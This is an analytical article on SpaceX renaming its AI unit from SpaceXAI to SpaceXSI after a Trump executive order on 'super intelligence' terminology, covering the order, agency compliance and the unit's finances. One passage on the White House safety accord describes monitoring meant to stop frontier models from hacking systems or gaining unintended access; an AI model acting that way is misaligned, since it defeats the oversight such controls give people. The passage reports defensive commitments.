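# The renaming of SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order

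## What Musk announced, and when the name changed

SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the artificial intelligence unit of SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs. The unit makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Musk announced the change from its previous name, SpaceXAI, on October 4, 2026, in a one-line reply to another user on the social network X. Five days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By October 10, the unit's X account had the new name.

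### The company, the unit and the words

Musk incorporated SpaceX, much the older company, in California in March 2002 as Space Exploration Technologies. Space Daily's *SpaceX's full legal name is Space Exploration Technologies Corporation* (2026) treats that name as an early clue that he was not planning an ordinary aerospace company. His October posts did not affect the parent company's name. He is its chief executive, chairman and chief engineer. SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Gil (2026) reported in *Softbank CEO Shoots Down Musk’s Plan for Orbital Data Centers* that the listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

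Musk founded xAI as a separate company in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk explained the purchase by saying he wants to put data centers, the large computer installations that train and run AI models, into orbit. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) takes its headline from that explanation. But Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told investors in June that the costs of orbital data centers would probably outweigh the benefits. According to Gil, he also argued that the next few years will matter far more to the contest over AI than anything a decade away.

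By August, Musk had gone further and was forecasting that AI would bring in 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years, according to Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*. He was also asking SpaceX employees to think of themselves as Grok's "parents", because the model would train on company data. Musk has an interest in the revenue forecast, so it should be treated with caution, but it is useful context for his description of all of SpaceX, including its rocket business, as a "super intelligence company".

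About two weeks before the name change, SpaceX released Grok 4.7, with safety upgrades and a greater capacity for long, multi-step tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Musk did not present the new name as marking that release or any other.

Musk announced the rename on X, formerly Twitter. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI unit as the business behind both Grok and X, so the network belongs to the unit he was renaming.

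Artificial intelligence (AI) is the capacity of computer systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as using language or writing software. Superintelligence, written as one word, is an older research term for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. "Super intelligence" (SI), written as two words, is the term in Trump's order. For now it covers the same technology that US law already defines as AI, so a product can count as SI without superhuman ability.

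Reporters did not distinguish between "super intelligence" and "superintelligence." Constantin uses the single word both for the order's term and for Musk's description of SpaceX. "A superintelligence company" sounds like a firm that has built, or plans to build, a mind superior to any human's, while "a super intelligence company" may just mean "an AI company" in the new federal vocabulary. Musk wrote two words, which fits the second meaning better, but the spelling is weak evidence on its own because people are careless about spaces in posts.

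### The posts of October 4

In September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "super" was a "much more accurate term" than "artificial". On September 29, the day of the order, Musk attended a White House luncheon on super intelligence and spoke to reporters outside the West Wing. The same day he and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits for companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

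Musk's first post, made at about 4:40 a.m. Washington time on Sunday, October 4, consisted of three short lines, "No more AI", "SI" and "It's better". Accounts differ on whether these were one post or several, but *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) embeds the original, which is a single post. The time comes from the post's identifying number, in which X encodes the time of posting.

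At that point Musk had endorsed the word but had said nothing about his own company. A user named X Freeze then asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk's entire announcement was his reply: "Yes, we will make that change."

Musk may have taken up a suggestion on the spot, having praised the term itself a little earlier, or SpaceX may already have been planning the change and the question gave him an occasion to confirm it. The order of events and his words, "We will make that change," are consistent with both. If he improvised the rename, a considered business strategy behind the new name would be less likely. Improvisation would be weaker evidence about whether he wanted to please Trump, since people can do that on impulse too.

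Two further posts that day used the same vocabulary. In one, Musk wrote that "SpaceX is a super intelligence company", which extended the label from the AI unit to its parent. Given his revenue forecast, this looks like a claim about where SpaceX's money will come from, and not necessarily about how intelligent Grok is.

The other post was "I love SI slopcore". "Slop" is slang for low-quality, mass-produced text and images made with AI, and "-core" is an internet suffix for a style or aesthetic. The post is a joke, so it is weak evidence of what Musk meant by SI, but the joke depends on changing one letter of the familiar phrase "AI slop". If SI meant an intellect beyond the best human minds, "SI slop" would be close to a contradiction. Musk seems to have been using SI as it is used in the order, as a substitute for AI.

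None of these posts mentions Trump or the order. The only reason Musk gave was "It's better", without saying in what way. Reporters made the connection to the White House, with varying confidence. Reuters wrote that the rename was "following" Trump's push for the term, in the story that ran as KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*. Chu (2026) uses the same word in its headline, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. "Following" can mean either "after" or "in obedience to". The summary published with Frank's article explicitly attributes the rebrand to Trump's request that technology companies adopt the term.

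Musk almost certainly took the term "Super Intelligence" from Trump. He adopted it within days of the order, after signing an accord with the term in its title. The posts don't establish why. He may have thought it was a good term, wanted to flatter Trump, or found it amusing.

### From a promise to a changed account

On October 4, Musk gave no date for the change and no details beyond the reply itself. SpaceX made no formal announcement. SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the unit's X account still had the old name when KSL posted the story. Musk also did not say whether he meant a legal change to the registered name or only a rebrand, which requires little more than a new logo and account name.

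Some of the coverage, such as Chu's headline from the same afternoon, described Musk's rebranding of the unit in the present tense, as if it were already happening. Reuters reported only what he said he would do, and Constantin still wrote "if the change goes ahead" on October 5. The cautious wording was right, given what anyone outside the company could know that weekend.

TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026) also questioned whether the change would happen. It reported that the company's website and X account still used the old name on October 5, and that Musk has promised things that never happened, such as a cage fight with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

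It is sensible to doubt Musk's announcements, but this renaming was easier to carry out than the cage fight, which depended on an opponent turning up. It needed no cooperation from outside Musk's own companies and cost little, and he had already renamed the same business in July.

Musk followed through within the week, posting a screenshot on October 10 of the unit's official account under the name "SpaceX Super Intelligence", with the handle @SpaceXSI. 每日经济新闻, a Chinese financial daily, described the image the next day in a one-sentence bulletin, *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026). The change was more than a joke in the display name, which an X account's owner can set to almost anything, because the handle, the account's unique identifier, had changed too.

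The account's name changed sometime in the five or six days between October 5, when TechSpot saw the old name, and when Musk posted the screenshot showing the new one. The screenshot is slightly odd proof, since Musk is an interested party and his company runs the network, but this hardly matters because the company's website soon showed the new name too.

On October 22 SpaceXSI published *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), which announced a program for firms that build products on Grok or help customers install it. More than 130 companies had taken part in an early version. One launch partner, the consulting firm Bain & Company, called the unit "SpaceXSI" in its endorsement. By then the name was in ordinary commercial use on a page meant for paying customers.

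The company had not fully put "No more AI" into practice. In the same endorsement, which the company published under its new name, Bain described a shift from "AI-assisted to AI-led software development". The product was still called Grok, and the website still used its xAI-era address. The account and the partner program show that the brand changed, but not whether any registered company name changed with it.

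People disagree about why Musk changed the name and whether it matters. His own explanation is that SI is better, which is most naturally read as Trump's argument that "super" more accurately describes what these systems can now do. A less flattering explanation is that Musk adopted the president's word to stay in his favor. Another criticism is that the name contradicts Musk's own warnings that superintelligence is a danger to humanity. A further view, compatible with any of these, is that SpaceX changed a label and left the business as it was.

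## What Trump's order requires, and whether it applied to SpaceX

The order did not require SpaceX to rename anything. Trump addressed it to executive departments and agencies, and it governs the words they use in their own documents. SpaceX sells launches and other services to the government, but that does not make the order apply to its name. Musk was legally free to choose, so his motive remains a question. The order is still relevant to that question because it sets the official meaning of "super intelligence" and shows that a company faced little legal risk if it ignored the term.

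### From "genius" to "super"

Trump disliked the word "artificial" long before he chose a replacement. In July 2025, while announcing a plan to make the United States a major AI exporter, he complained about the name and called the technology "pure genius". TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else* took this as a half-suggestion of the name "Genius Intelligence", or GI, which did not catch on.

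In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Keeping "artificial intelligence" wasn't an option, so the poll doesn't show whether even Trump's followers wanted a change. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation, and that Trump went from speech to policy in a week.

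Trump did not coin the term. Several days before the order, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art", "superintelligence", which researchers already used.

Trump also held talks in September with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and one report said the two men agreed on the new word. That agreement is unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is weak. The closest support is Trump's remark on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, in an interview that aired on November 8, that Xi is "all in to SI, as I call it". The quotation appears in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of statements and web pages connected with the order. Trump presents the term as his own, and Xi could fully support the technology without having any view about its English name. Trump is also the only source for Xi's position here,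 and he was promoting the term at the time.

### What agencies have to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it on October 2. Under its central sentence, the executive branch "shall use" the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting".

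The first part is fairly easy to apply. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, reports that it covers official communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. Agencies must make the switch to the maximum extent the law allows. Stanciuc reads that qualification as an admission that the order may not reach far. This seems too strong, since few laws dictate the wording of press releases or web pages, which are most of what the public sees.

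The exemptions mostly cover existing documents. Agencies don't have to revise contracts, grants, regulations, presidential actions or other historical documents that they have already issued. Statutes also stay as they are, because only Congress can amend them. For instance, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee is named in the US Code, so a president can't change its legal name by order. An agency may therefore write "super intelligence" in a press release about a body whose legal name contains "artificial intelligence".

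Trump gave agencies no deadline for switching terms, so Inside the Suits argues that a government page still using "AI" "has broken nothing". The order binds only the federal executive branch, so Congress, the courts and the states can use whatever term they prefer. California's governor promptly told his state's agencies to keep the old one.

The second part of the sentence is stranger, because it is unclear what it would mean for an official not to acknowledge a word in the statutes they carry out. A company with "AI" in its name might have read it broadly and worried that agencies would refuse to deal with it under that name. Nothing in the agencies' later conduct supports this reading, and the Energy Department's conduct, described below, goes against it.

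### The borrowed definition and the missing one

For now, Trump's order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. It describes AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the fuller text, which adds that such systems take in information from machines and people, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use those models to come up with options.

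This definition has no minimum level of ability. A program that recommends films or flags suspicious card payments would probably meet it. Grok meets it, as did its much weaker first version.

The definition also fits poorly with the reasons Trump gave for the change. The passages of the order quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, are about "today's frontier systems", which the order describes as doing much more than imitating or automating parts of human intelligence. That is a reason to rename the most advanced models, but the order applies the new name to everything, including film recommendations. There is a practical case for this, because officials would otherwise need two words and a rule for choosing between them. But it also means that the government's use of the word is not evidence that a given system is unusually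 capable.

Trump meant the arrangement to be temporary. He gave his assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation defining super intelligence. Kratsios was to consider whether the new definition should expand or replace the existing definition of AI, identify other laws that would need matching amendments, and recommend any further executive action. The American law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, which promoted American technology and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. The firm thought the amendments might extend to the CHIPS and Science Act and to the laws that authorize federal AI research and standards work.

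The 60 days ended on November 28, and no proposal seems to have become public. Eight days later, Giella gave the borrowed definition as the one in force and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may still have met the deadline. The order requires him to send the draft to the president, so the White House could have a finished text that it hasn't released.

Publication would not settle much. Trump could change the order's working definition with another order, but changing the statutory definition requires an act of Congress, and at least some members are hostile to the idea. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said in early December that Congress would not call AI "SI" from next year, except for a frontier language model at or near the level of real superintelligence. Lieu can't guarantee how his colleagues will vote. His proposed usage is closer to the order's reasoning than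 the order's own definition is, because it reserves "SI" for the most capable systems.

Musk therefore took on a name whose official meaning could still change. If Congress adopted something like Lieu's threshold, "SpaceX Super Intelligence" would start to sound like a claim about Grok's abilities, and the company might have to defend it.

### Whether a company or contractor had to follow

Lawyers who advised clients in the first days after the signing treated the order as an instruction to agencies. Dickey (2026), an attorney at the law firm Dykema, writes in *AI by any other name?* that the immediate change is "linguistic" and leaves existing legal definitions alone. Wiley says the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Neither Dickey nor Wiley finds a duty for private companies to adopt the term or rename themselves. Inside the Suits says of Musk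 that "nothing obliges him to use the term."

It is harder to determine how the order affects federal contractors, and SpaceX is a large one. Its existing contracts did not change. For new ones, Wiley expected agencies to start writing "SI" in solicitations, guidance and other procurement documents. Bidders would then need to know that SI means AI, and might use the term in their proposals to match the request. An agency could conceivably also ask a contractor to write "SI" in a report intended for publication, because the order's list includes reports. But these changes concern only the wording of documents, so SpaceX could make them all and keep the name SpaceXAI.

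The Energy Department has since announced research awards using the new term for the program as a whole, but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their titles, Giella reports. If the department can fund those projects, it can presumably pay a company with "AI" in its name. OpenAI, whose name also ends in "AI" and which had a leader at the same White House table, has not changed its name.

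If anything, the legal considerations leaned slightly against a rename. Dickey warned that organizations would have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal materials and "AI" in statutes, state laws, contracts and their own policies, and that the two terms might not match in every legal context. Wiley raised a similar concern about international industry standards. A company that switches entirely to "SI" has to do more of this translation than one that keeps "AI" and learns to recognize the new term. The extra work is small and unlikely to have deterred Musk, but a company thinking only about compliance would have had no reason to rename itself.

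Trump has sometimes talked as if the rule were broader. He has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". On October 27, in a post asking when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch, he promised that "we will be officially BANNING the term" in "all relevant documents, and everything else". "Everything else" is vague, and he did not name a legal instrument. Giella's December account describes no order on terminology except the one from September. The post came more than three weeks after Musk announced the new name, so it can't have caused the change.

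Musk was already using the term on October 2, two days before he announced the rename, when he wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was "now acing accounting tests" ("fka" means "formerly known as"). He seems to have been trying out the new word, half as a joke. The post makes it a little less likely that the user who suggested "SpaceXSI" on October 4 gave him an idea he wasn't already close to.

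### The accord that Musk did sign

On September 29, Musk signed a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other five signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) makes clear that the accord and the order are separate documents, although Stanciuc describes the signed pages as if they were part of the order. Anyone who took them for one text would conclude that Musk had agreed to the new terminology.

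What he signed was about safety. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its starting principle is that developers must answer for the safety of their own frontier models and earn the public's trust. Edwards sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Monitoring during training and deployment, to track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. This concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and is meant to stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access in ways nobody intended.
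- A dedicated internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has corrected the problems it found.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same safeguards independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that fixes happen.

Edwards lists no promise about vocabulary among these terms. The accord has "super intelligence" in its title but does not appear to require signatories to use the phrase. A clause committing six technology leaders to say it would have been an obvious headline on the day Trump imposed it on his own government, so the lack of coverage is some evidence that no such clause exists. Agreeing to sign a paper with the president's phrase in its title did not by itself commit Musk to using it.

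The accord was also voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and other reporters. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was already considering whether to give the accord legal force.

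On October 4, the day of Musk's announcement, Trump said he was forming a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of National Intelligence. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* that it is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Clayton leads it with the Pentagon's research chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

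*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A government deadline is hard to reconcile with a voluntary pledge. The article also describes a Senate bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If that is right, SpaceX and its rivals depend on the White House's goodwill more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Musk would then have had a practical reason to please Trump, even though no rule or promise covered his company's name.

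### How the agencies have complied

The White House was slow and inconsistent at first. Its fact sheet on the order applied the new term retroactively to the title of a March policy framework and to the previous administration's policies, but left "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged. On October 2, Inside the Suits found "Lead the World in AI" on the White House home page. AI.gov, the government's showcase site for the technology, used "AI" 45 times and never used "super intelligence". The White House adopted the new terms faster in new documents than on old pages. Its October 4 statement about international science used them seven times and did not use "AI".

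Other agencies had started by then. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term. The State Department's written instructions went furthest. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, an internal cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. It left legal language and historical records unchanged, closely following the order's exemptions.

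By October 29 the White House menu had "Lead the World in SI", though one "AI.Gov" link remained in it. AI.gov's title had changed to "SI.gov", and the site no longer used "AI" anywhere. The Internet Archive's copy from October 8 still had the old title, so the government's main website on the subject took more than a week to change. Musk, who was under no obligation, had his unit's account renamed by October 10, ten days before the press reported the State Department's cable. Renaming one account is much less work than revising a government's websites, so the comparison is only limited evidence of his eagerness.

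In December Giella found officials "mostly compliant", though some of the largest agencies still used both terms. One of her examples is the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. The page introduces the initiative as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. Both the order and the department's own cable cover this live page, so the mixed usage is a lapse, or at least an unfinished edit. It may not be a violation, because the order sets no deadline, but that excuse is less convincing after nearly ten weeks.

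It is not obvious that the order requires agencies to rename research projects. One Energy Department project is titled "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", or AXIS, and replacing "AI" with "SI" would change the acronym to SXIS.

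## Three names in one year, and what they meant for the business

SpaceX renamed its AI unit twice in 2026, from xAI to SpaceXAI in July and then to SpaceXSI in October. Neither rename came with a change of owner. Ownership had changed earlier, in March 2025 and February 2026, but the xAI name stayed in use after both deals.

| Date | What happened | Ownership | Name in public use |
|---|---|---|---|
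| 2023 | Musk founds xAI | Separate private company | xAI |
| March 28, 2025 | xAI buys X Holdings, the owner of X | X joins the xAI group | xAI (X keeps its own name) |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX buys X.AI Holdings Corp. | xAI and X join SpaceX | xAI |
| May 6, 2026 | Musk says xAI will stop being a separate company | No change | xAI, with SpaceXAI to follow |
| July 6, 2026 | The unit's X account and logo change | No change | SpaceXAI |
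| October 4–10, 2026 | Musk announces another name and the account follows | No change | SpaceXSI |

### From xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk founded xAI to compete with companies such as OpenAI, and said that its purpose was to understand the universe. Two years later xAI bought X, which he also controlled. He said the deal would combine X's data and audience with xAI's models and computers. Because the deal made X part of xAI, SpaceX now counts advertising on X as part of its AI business.

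SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, in a deal that valued the merged company at $1.25 trillion, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). Musk talked mostly about data centers in orbit, but *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed to the more ordinary benefit of giving xAI's research access to much more money. Later figures make this funding look at least as important as the orbital plan. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported raising about $86 billion from its June share sale and another $25 billion from bonds. It spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and construction that quarter, about six times what the AI business brought in.

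SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for the share sale, explains that after the February purchase the company restated its past results to include xAI and X, because the deals were between companies under common control. In effect, the accounts treat the three businesses as if they had always been together. This makes it easier to judge the renames, because the AI results are comparable across the whole period.

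On May 6, Musk said that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and that its products would carry the SpaceXAI brand. It is unclear whether he meant that xAI would cease to exist as a legal entity or only that it would stop operating on its own. *SpaceXAI Takes Off* (Ashraf, 2026) described the plan as full integration into SpaceX, which had by then owned xAI for three months.

On the day Musk introduced the SpaceXAI brand, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, whose Claude models are among Grok's main competitors, use its Colossus 1 supercomputer, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). CryptoRank put the capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The rental deal turned out to matter far more to the accounts than the new brand did.

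The July change consisted of one post, "We are now @SpaceXAI", and a new logo that set the letters of xAI inside the SpaceX name. Pulse 2.0 (2026) linked it to a wider effort to combine AI, rockets, satellite internet and X. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026) notes that SpaceX kept a separate account for its rockets and launches. The "officially" in that headline is based on the account and the logo, which are weak evidence that any registered name changed.

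In October Musk gave a reason for preferring the term ("It's better") but no business reason for the new name. The account adopted the SpaceXAI name two months after his May statement, while the change to SpaceXSI took less than a week.

The unit had three names and two name changes in the year, though counts of the renames differ. The headline of Lange (2026), *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, counts three renames, and a line under it mentions a fourth name. The text correctly calls SpaceXSI the unit's third name since February and its second rebrand in under three months. The discrepancy probably comes from the article's timeline, which has four dates. These include the February purchase, which did not change the name, and the May statement, which announced the name that took effect in July.

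### How far SpaceX has adopted the new name

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on October 20. In the filing, it renamed its Artificial Intelligence segment "Super Intelligence", as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reported. A segment is a part of a business whose results a listed company reports separately. In August, SpaceX had still called the segment "AI".

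This is better evidence of adoption than an account name on X. Investors rely on formal filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and companies don't usually include a chief executive's jokes in them. SpaceX also applied the "Super Intelligence" label retroactively. Nobody called the unit SpaceXSI during the quarter, which ended on September 30, four days before Musk's reply to X Freeze.

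Besides Grok, the segment includes the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to other companies, the coding tool Cursor and the social network X. Its third-quarter revenue included $538 million from advertising, which SpaceX now reports as Super Intelligence revenue. The old label, "artificial intelligence", didn't obviously describe selling ads on a social network either. Investors can't learn much from the segment's name about what it sells.

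A company can call its segments more or less what it likes without changing which legal entity employs the engineers, owns Grok or signs contracts. It is unclear whether SpaceX has renamed any subsidiary, applied to register SpaceXSI as a trademark, or put the name into Grok's terms of service. The terms of service would be especially informative, because they ought to identify the company a user is contracting with. A trademark application would show that SpaceX expected to keep the name long enough to be worth protecting.

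SpaceX has adopted the new name unevenly in public, renaming the unit's X account but not Grok. Keeping the product name probably spared SpaceX most of the cost of the rename, because far more people use Grok than know which company makes it.

Financial reporters now use the segment's new name, but they tend to call it the AI segment as well. Rogers (2026) uses "AI segment" in the headline, *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, and "Super Intelligence revenue" in the line below it. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, introduces "SpaceX's buzzy AI segment" and puts the new name in quotation marks. This seems sensible, because readers who look up SpaceX's August results will find no segment called Super Intelligence.

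### The investors' objection

Lange's main point is that SpaceX collects the same amount from each customer and pays the same price for each chip whatever it calls the unit, so shareholders should not treat the rename as business news. He also objects that shareholders learned of it from posts on X, with no timetable or formal announcement.

I think the objection can be made stronger than this.

A brand gains value as people get used to it, but SpaceX gave up the xAI name after three years and the SpaceXAI name after three months. Customers, partners and job applicants had to learn two new names in 2026. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, enough to decide nearly anything that shareholders vote on. The other shareholders therefore depend heavily on the company to tell them promptly and clearly what it is doing, and a one-line reply to a stranger at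 the weekend is a poor way to inform them.

The complaint about disclosure was fair when Lange published it on October 6, but it was much weaker two weeks later, because by then the unit's account had changed and SpaceX had recorded the segment's new name in an SEC filing. The July rename was also announced in a post on X, although that post came from the unit's own account and described a change already made. A division's name also matters little, and the same casualness about a large contract or an acquisition would be much more serious.

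### What the accounts show

Lange's summary wrongly attributes a $541 million loss to the AI division, though his text correctly attributes it to the whole company. SpaceX's release shows a second-quarter net loss of $541 million for the company and an operating loss of $1.257 billion for the AI segment. Profits from Starlink, the satellite internet business, more than covered the AI loss, but the rocket business lost another $542 million.

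AI revenue has grown very quickly under every name:

| Quarter of 2026 | Unit's name | AI revenue | Share of SpaceX's revenue | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | xAI | $0.82 billion | 17% | $7.7 billion |
| Second | xAI | $2.56 billion | 33% | $15.8 billion |
| Third | SpaceXAI from July 6 | $7.56 billion | 52% | $16.4 billion |

The July rename to SpaceXAI had no visible effect on revenue growth in these figures. Revenue roughly tripled in the second quarter, when the unit was still xAI, and roughly tripled again in the third, under the new name. The comparison is crude because the third quarter also includes revenue from Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion, but removing that revenue would make any effect of the brand look even smaller.

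The October rename can't have affected any of these numbers, because the third quarter ended before Musk announced it. The fourth quarter will be the first with SpaceXSI in use, but the name's effect will be hard to separate from everything else that is changing.

SpaceX attributed its third-quarter growth to new cloud services agreements, the Cursor purchase and wider use of Grok, none of which involves branding. In the second quarter, the new cloud agreements had brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) reported that a single buyer, identified by SpaceX only as "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of the whole company's revenue, and said it was probably Anthropic. If that share is for the quarter, it is about $1.5 billion, or some 60% of AI revenue. Such a customer is renting chips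 and electricity. Anthropic sells its own models under its own name, so it has little reason to care what its supplier is called.

Profit is harder to judge than revenue. In the second quarter the segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, but that measure of profit leaves out several costs, including $1.89 billion of depreciation, the gradual loss of value of equipment. The operating loss is a better guide because the business spends most of its money on chips and data centers.

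By the third quarter the AI segment had probably become profitable. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, of which Starlink earned $2.37 billion, so the AI and rocket segments together made about $0.42 billion. The rocket segment lost money in both previous quarters. If it did so again, the AI segment made more than $0.42 billion, its first operating profit of the year. SpaceX's net income was $4.4 billion, but at least $1.6 billion of that must have come from outside its ordinary operations.

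So Lange was right that the name did not matter to the results, though they soon looked much better than the ones he was writing about. The question for shareholders is whether the growth will pay for the spending. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending will rise from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in fiscal 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. In August, SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its first results as a listed company, even though revenue had grown 92% in a year and the SpaceXAI brand was only a month old.

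### The case for one brand

SpaceX's defenders can reply that putting rockets, computing and AI under one name has commercial value, even if the accounts don't show it. In its prospectus, SpaceX (2026) argued that buying xAI combined its launch business and communications network with xAI's ability to develop AI, and that its reusable rockets and satellite factories could put large amounts of AI computing into orbit quickly and cheaply. In August it attributed its revenue growth to "extreme vertical integration", meaning that it owns many stages of its supply chain. A customer might eventually buy computing in orbit, the network connection and the AI model from the same supplier, and a shared name would make that offer easier to understand.

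A shared name may also help shareholders understand what they own. SpaceX told them before the June listing that most of its value would come from AI. By the second quarter, space was already the smallest of its three segments (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI both correct the impression that the company's revenue comes only from rockets.

This is a reasonable argument for the July rename but a much weaker one for the October rename, because "SpaceXAI" already joined the two businesses in one name. Changing "AI" to "SI" also replaced a term that every customer knows with one that many will need explained. The new name could help SpaceX stand out among the many companies with "AI" in their names, and it matches Musk's description of the parent as a "super intelligence company", but neither benefit looks large.

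The argument also depends on a business that SpaceX has yet to build. The AI revenue of 2026 came largely from data centers on the ground, such as Colossus, which a company without rockets could have leased to Anthropic. The merger did help pay for them by giving the AI unit access to money from SpaceX's share sale and bonds. But that benefit came from the change of ownership in February, five months before the unit had SpaceX in its name.

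The brand is more likely to matter with ordinary businesses, which have to choose between Grok and its competitors and may know little about any of them. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued on October 22 that the AI investment boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceXSI launched its partner program for businesses the same day. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX's filing doesn't list its cloud customers' industries or show how much Super Intelligence revenue came from outside technology, so investors can't yet tell how much of the business depends on customers whom a name might sway.

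## The case that "super intelligence" is the more accurate name

The new name has brought SpaceX no measurable business benefit, so Musk may simply have meant it when he wrote, "It's better." Trump has defended the term as a more accurate description of the technology, and he has a point. The best AI systems of late 2026 outperform human experts at some very hard intellectual tasks, and the word "artificial" doesn't convey that. But researchers had long used "superintelligence" for something far more capable than any public system, and Grok is well behind the best of those systems.

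### What Trump and Musk have argued

In his UN speech on September 22, Trump said he hoped the rest of the world would adopt his "much more accurate term" too (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'*). On November 28 he complained on Truth Social that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* never use it. "It is a far more accurate name," Trump (2026) wrote. "It's SUPER, not Artificial!"

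He didn't explain on either occasion what makes "super" accurate. He was also promoting the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that Trump used his UN speech to promise to encourage it instead of reining it in. A promoter will like an impressive name whether or not it is accurate, so Trump's confidence isn't much evidence. His online poll, which Jira places before the speech, isn't much evidence either, since people can vote for a name because they like how it sounds.

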